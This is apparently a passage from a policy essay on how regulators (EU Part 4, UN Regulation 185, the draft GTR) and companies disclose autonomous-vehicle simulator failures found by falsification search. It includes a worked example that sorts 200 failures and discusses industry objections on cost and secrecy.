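Part 4 does not mention evidence produced by optimization. The closest provision requires manufacturers to explore the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make it unstable or unrealistic. A falsification search could help, since it tends to find such combinations. But the provision concerns the simulator's behavior, and doesn't require a manufacturer to report how a search chose its scenarios, how many failures engineers rejected, or why.

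This omission matters because ordinary validation can miss the errors that a search exploits. Suppose a simulator is wrong in 1% of scenarios. There is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen validation tests will miss all of them. The simulator then looks accurate, but a search that runs thousands of scenarios may find most of its failures in that 1%.

### The United Nations rules

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two legal forms because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

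UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that belong to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval, is not in force as of early December 2026. UN News (2026) reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month, but the formal notice issued on July 30 gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

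The other form is a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) under a 1998 agreement to which the United States is a party. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a GTR does not automatically become national law. Each country starts its own process to incorporate all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it can't.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a one-paragraph summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the GTR proposal would require manufacturers to combine simulation with track and road tests and to document a safety case. The summary does not mention optimization, but it is too short to show whether the full text has requirements about it.

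According to Sidley, the draft GTR emphasizes that companies and authorities must understand a simulator's limitations before relying on its results. A proposed amendment from June 2026 would explicitly require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

How to handle uncertainty is less settled, at least for wider uses of simulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues in separate UN talks on letting simulation replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations.

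The draft GTR included an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected that the draft did not specify what qualifications reviewers need or whether they must come from outside the company. Authorities could also run confirmatory tests, and a European Commission proposal summarized by GlobalAutoRegs would allow these to be virtual. If an authority ran the tests in the manufacturer's own simulator, the tests would repeat that simulator's errors.

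The guidance document for both sets of rules is still a draft and may be adopted in March 2027, according to a GlobalAutoRegs page. The final version could still explain how to report failures found by a search.

### What two companies disclosed

Two research papers from 2025 show how differently companies report simulator problems. Neither is a safety case, so neither had to meet these requirements.

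Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple excused 182 of their GIGAFLOW policy's 187 collisions in Waymax, and others can check those judgments against the published videos. The review started from reported collisions, so it could not reveal any that the simulator had missed.

Goff and colleagues at comma.ai explained how their policy exploited artifacts in redrawn images, but not how strongly it relied on them before or after the fix. A safety case needs information for checking excluded failures and for understanding how a policy exploits a simulator. Apple's paper is more useful for the first purpose, and comma.ai's for the second.

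### An example with 200 failures

Suppose a search ran 20,000 scenarios with crossing pedestrians and returned 200 failures. An adequate disclosure would identify the versions of the driving software and the simulator, the score that the search maximized, and the limits on how pedestrians could move. It would also say when the team settled its rules for sorting failures, because a team that writes the rules after seeing the results can choose ones that exclude inconvenient cases.

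The team reran all 200 failures ten times each, examined the original recordings and sorted the failures as follows:

| Result | Failures | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected: overlap at the start | 41 | Two objects overlapped in the first step, and this caused the crash |
| Rejected: no contact | 33 | The exact outlines of car and pedestrian never touched |
| Rejected: impossible movement | 16 | The pedestrian exceeded the stated acceleration limit just before contact |
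| Unavoidable | 14 | A careful model driver, who also slowed down early for visible hazards, still crashed |
| Confirmed | 50 | The failure recurred in a second simulator, and engineers traced it to a fault in the driving software |
| Unresolved | 46 | No other rule applied |

The 33 failures without contact stay on file as near misses. Of the 46 unresolved failures, 24 never recurred in the ten reruns. The team did not reject these 24, because ten reruns can easily miss a rare failure. Another 20 recurred in the first simulator but not in the second, and nobody found the cause.

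The last two unresolved failures come from track tests. The team took eight failures that met the rule for confirmation and tested them on a track. Six failed for the same reason as in simulation and stayed in the confirmed group. The other two passed seven runs each, so the team moved them to the unresolved group. The disclosure should make clear that physical evidence supports only six of the 50 confirmed failures.

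An engineer from outside the development team re-examined 30 randomly chosen rejections and agreed with all of them. At 95% confidence, as many as seven of the 90 rejections could still be wrong.

Finally, the team reran a random sample of 500 of the 19,800 passes in the second simulator. Three ended in a collision. Engineers traced two of these to faults in the driving software and could not explain the third. If the sample is typical, about 80 of the passes would end in collisions caused by such faults if rerun, although the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 285. The search may therefore have missed more genuine failures than the 50 it confirmed.

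### Why a shorter report is not enough

The company could report only the 50 confirmed failures and truthfully say it had fixed them all, while 46 others remained unexplained. If a third of those were genuine, the car would still have about 15 known ways to crash, some of which might share a cause.

A reader also could not tell this company from a less careful one that ran the same search, confirmed the same 50 failures and dismissed the other 150 as simulator errors without examining them. Both would report the same number of confirmed failures. Readers could tell the two apart if companies published the rejected failures and the rules they used to reject them.

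A final score leaves out even more. In this example, 1% of the runs failed, but counting only confirmed failures lowers the figure to 0.25% without any change to the car. Neither figure is a failure rate for real traffic. A rising score can also mislead, as it misled NVIDIA's PilotNet team. A company that reports a score should disclose whether it trained or tuned the policy in the same simulator, and how often it had already used any held-out test.

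### The objection of cost

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases in principle but considers the draft GTR's simulation requirements far too prescriptive. The requirements cover even the qualifications of individual employees, yet set no clear point at which validation is sufficient. The Alliance warns that this could lead to open-ended testing and that heavy documentation could slow software updates. It also doubts that any authority currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth.

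The example suggests that reporting failures need not take much computing or engineering time. Rerunning 200 failures ten times and 500 passes once takes 2,500 runs, or 12.5% of the original search, plus the runs needed to check failures in the second simulator. If each failure takes an hour to diagnose, all 200 would take one engineer about five weeks. The company would have to do much of this work anyway to find out which failures to fix. Track tests and a second simulator cost more, so it makes sense to require them only where the safety argument relies heavily on simulated results.

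EU law already allows some of this flexibility. Part 4 sorts simulation tools by how much they affect safety, and some don't need a full credibility assessment. Manufacturers can also reuse results from earlier assessments. The Alliance wants authorities to focus on whether simulation results are reliable rather than on employees' credentials. A record of rejected, confirmed and unresolved failures would help authorities judge that reliability.

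### The objection of secrecy

Safety cases can reveal design choices, test methods and relationships with suppliers. The Alliance proposes limiting disclosure to what is necessary for the assessment, requiring confidentiality agreements from everyone with access, and publishing redacted versions where appropriate.

Those measures would work well for search results. The approval authority could receive the recordings, software versions and diagnoses, while the public version contained only the counts, the sorting rules and the results of the pass sample. A competitor would learn little from reading that 41 crashes began with overlapping objects. But the public couldn't check the individual verdicts, so it would have to rely on whoever had seen the full record to vouch for the published numbers.

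Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, argues for independent assessment because safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance wants companies to be allowed to use internal reviewers who are organizationally separate from the developers. Internal reviewers know the simulator well and pose less risk to trade secrets, but they work for a company that benefits when they dismiss a failure. As a compromise, they could sort all the failures, and an outside assessor could re-examine a random sample of passes and dismissed failures. The assessor would have to choose the sample, since a company could otherwise select its most convincing cases.

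Approval authorities could also identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. The engineering association SAE proposed this in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Lawsuits are harder to deal with. The Alliance points out that American courts can give opposing parties broad access to company records, and it wants to stop those parties from using internal safety analyses as admissions. Without some protection, a company has a reason not to record that 46 failures remain unresolved. But complete protection could shield a company that knew about a dangerous fault and released the car anyway. A narrower rule could protect a company that honestly lists an unresolved failure, but still let courts examine what the company did about it.
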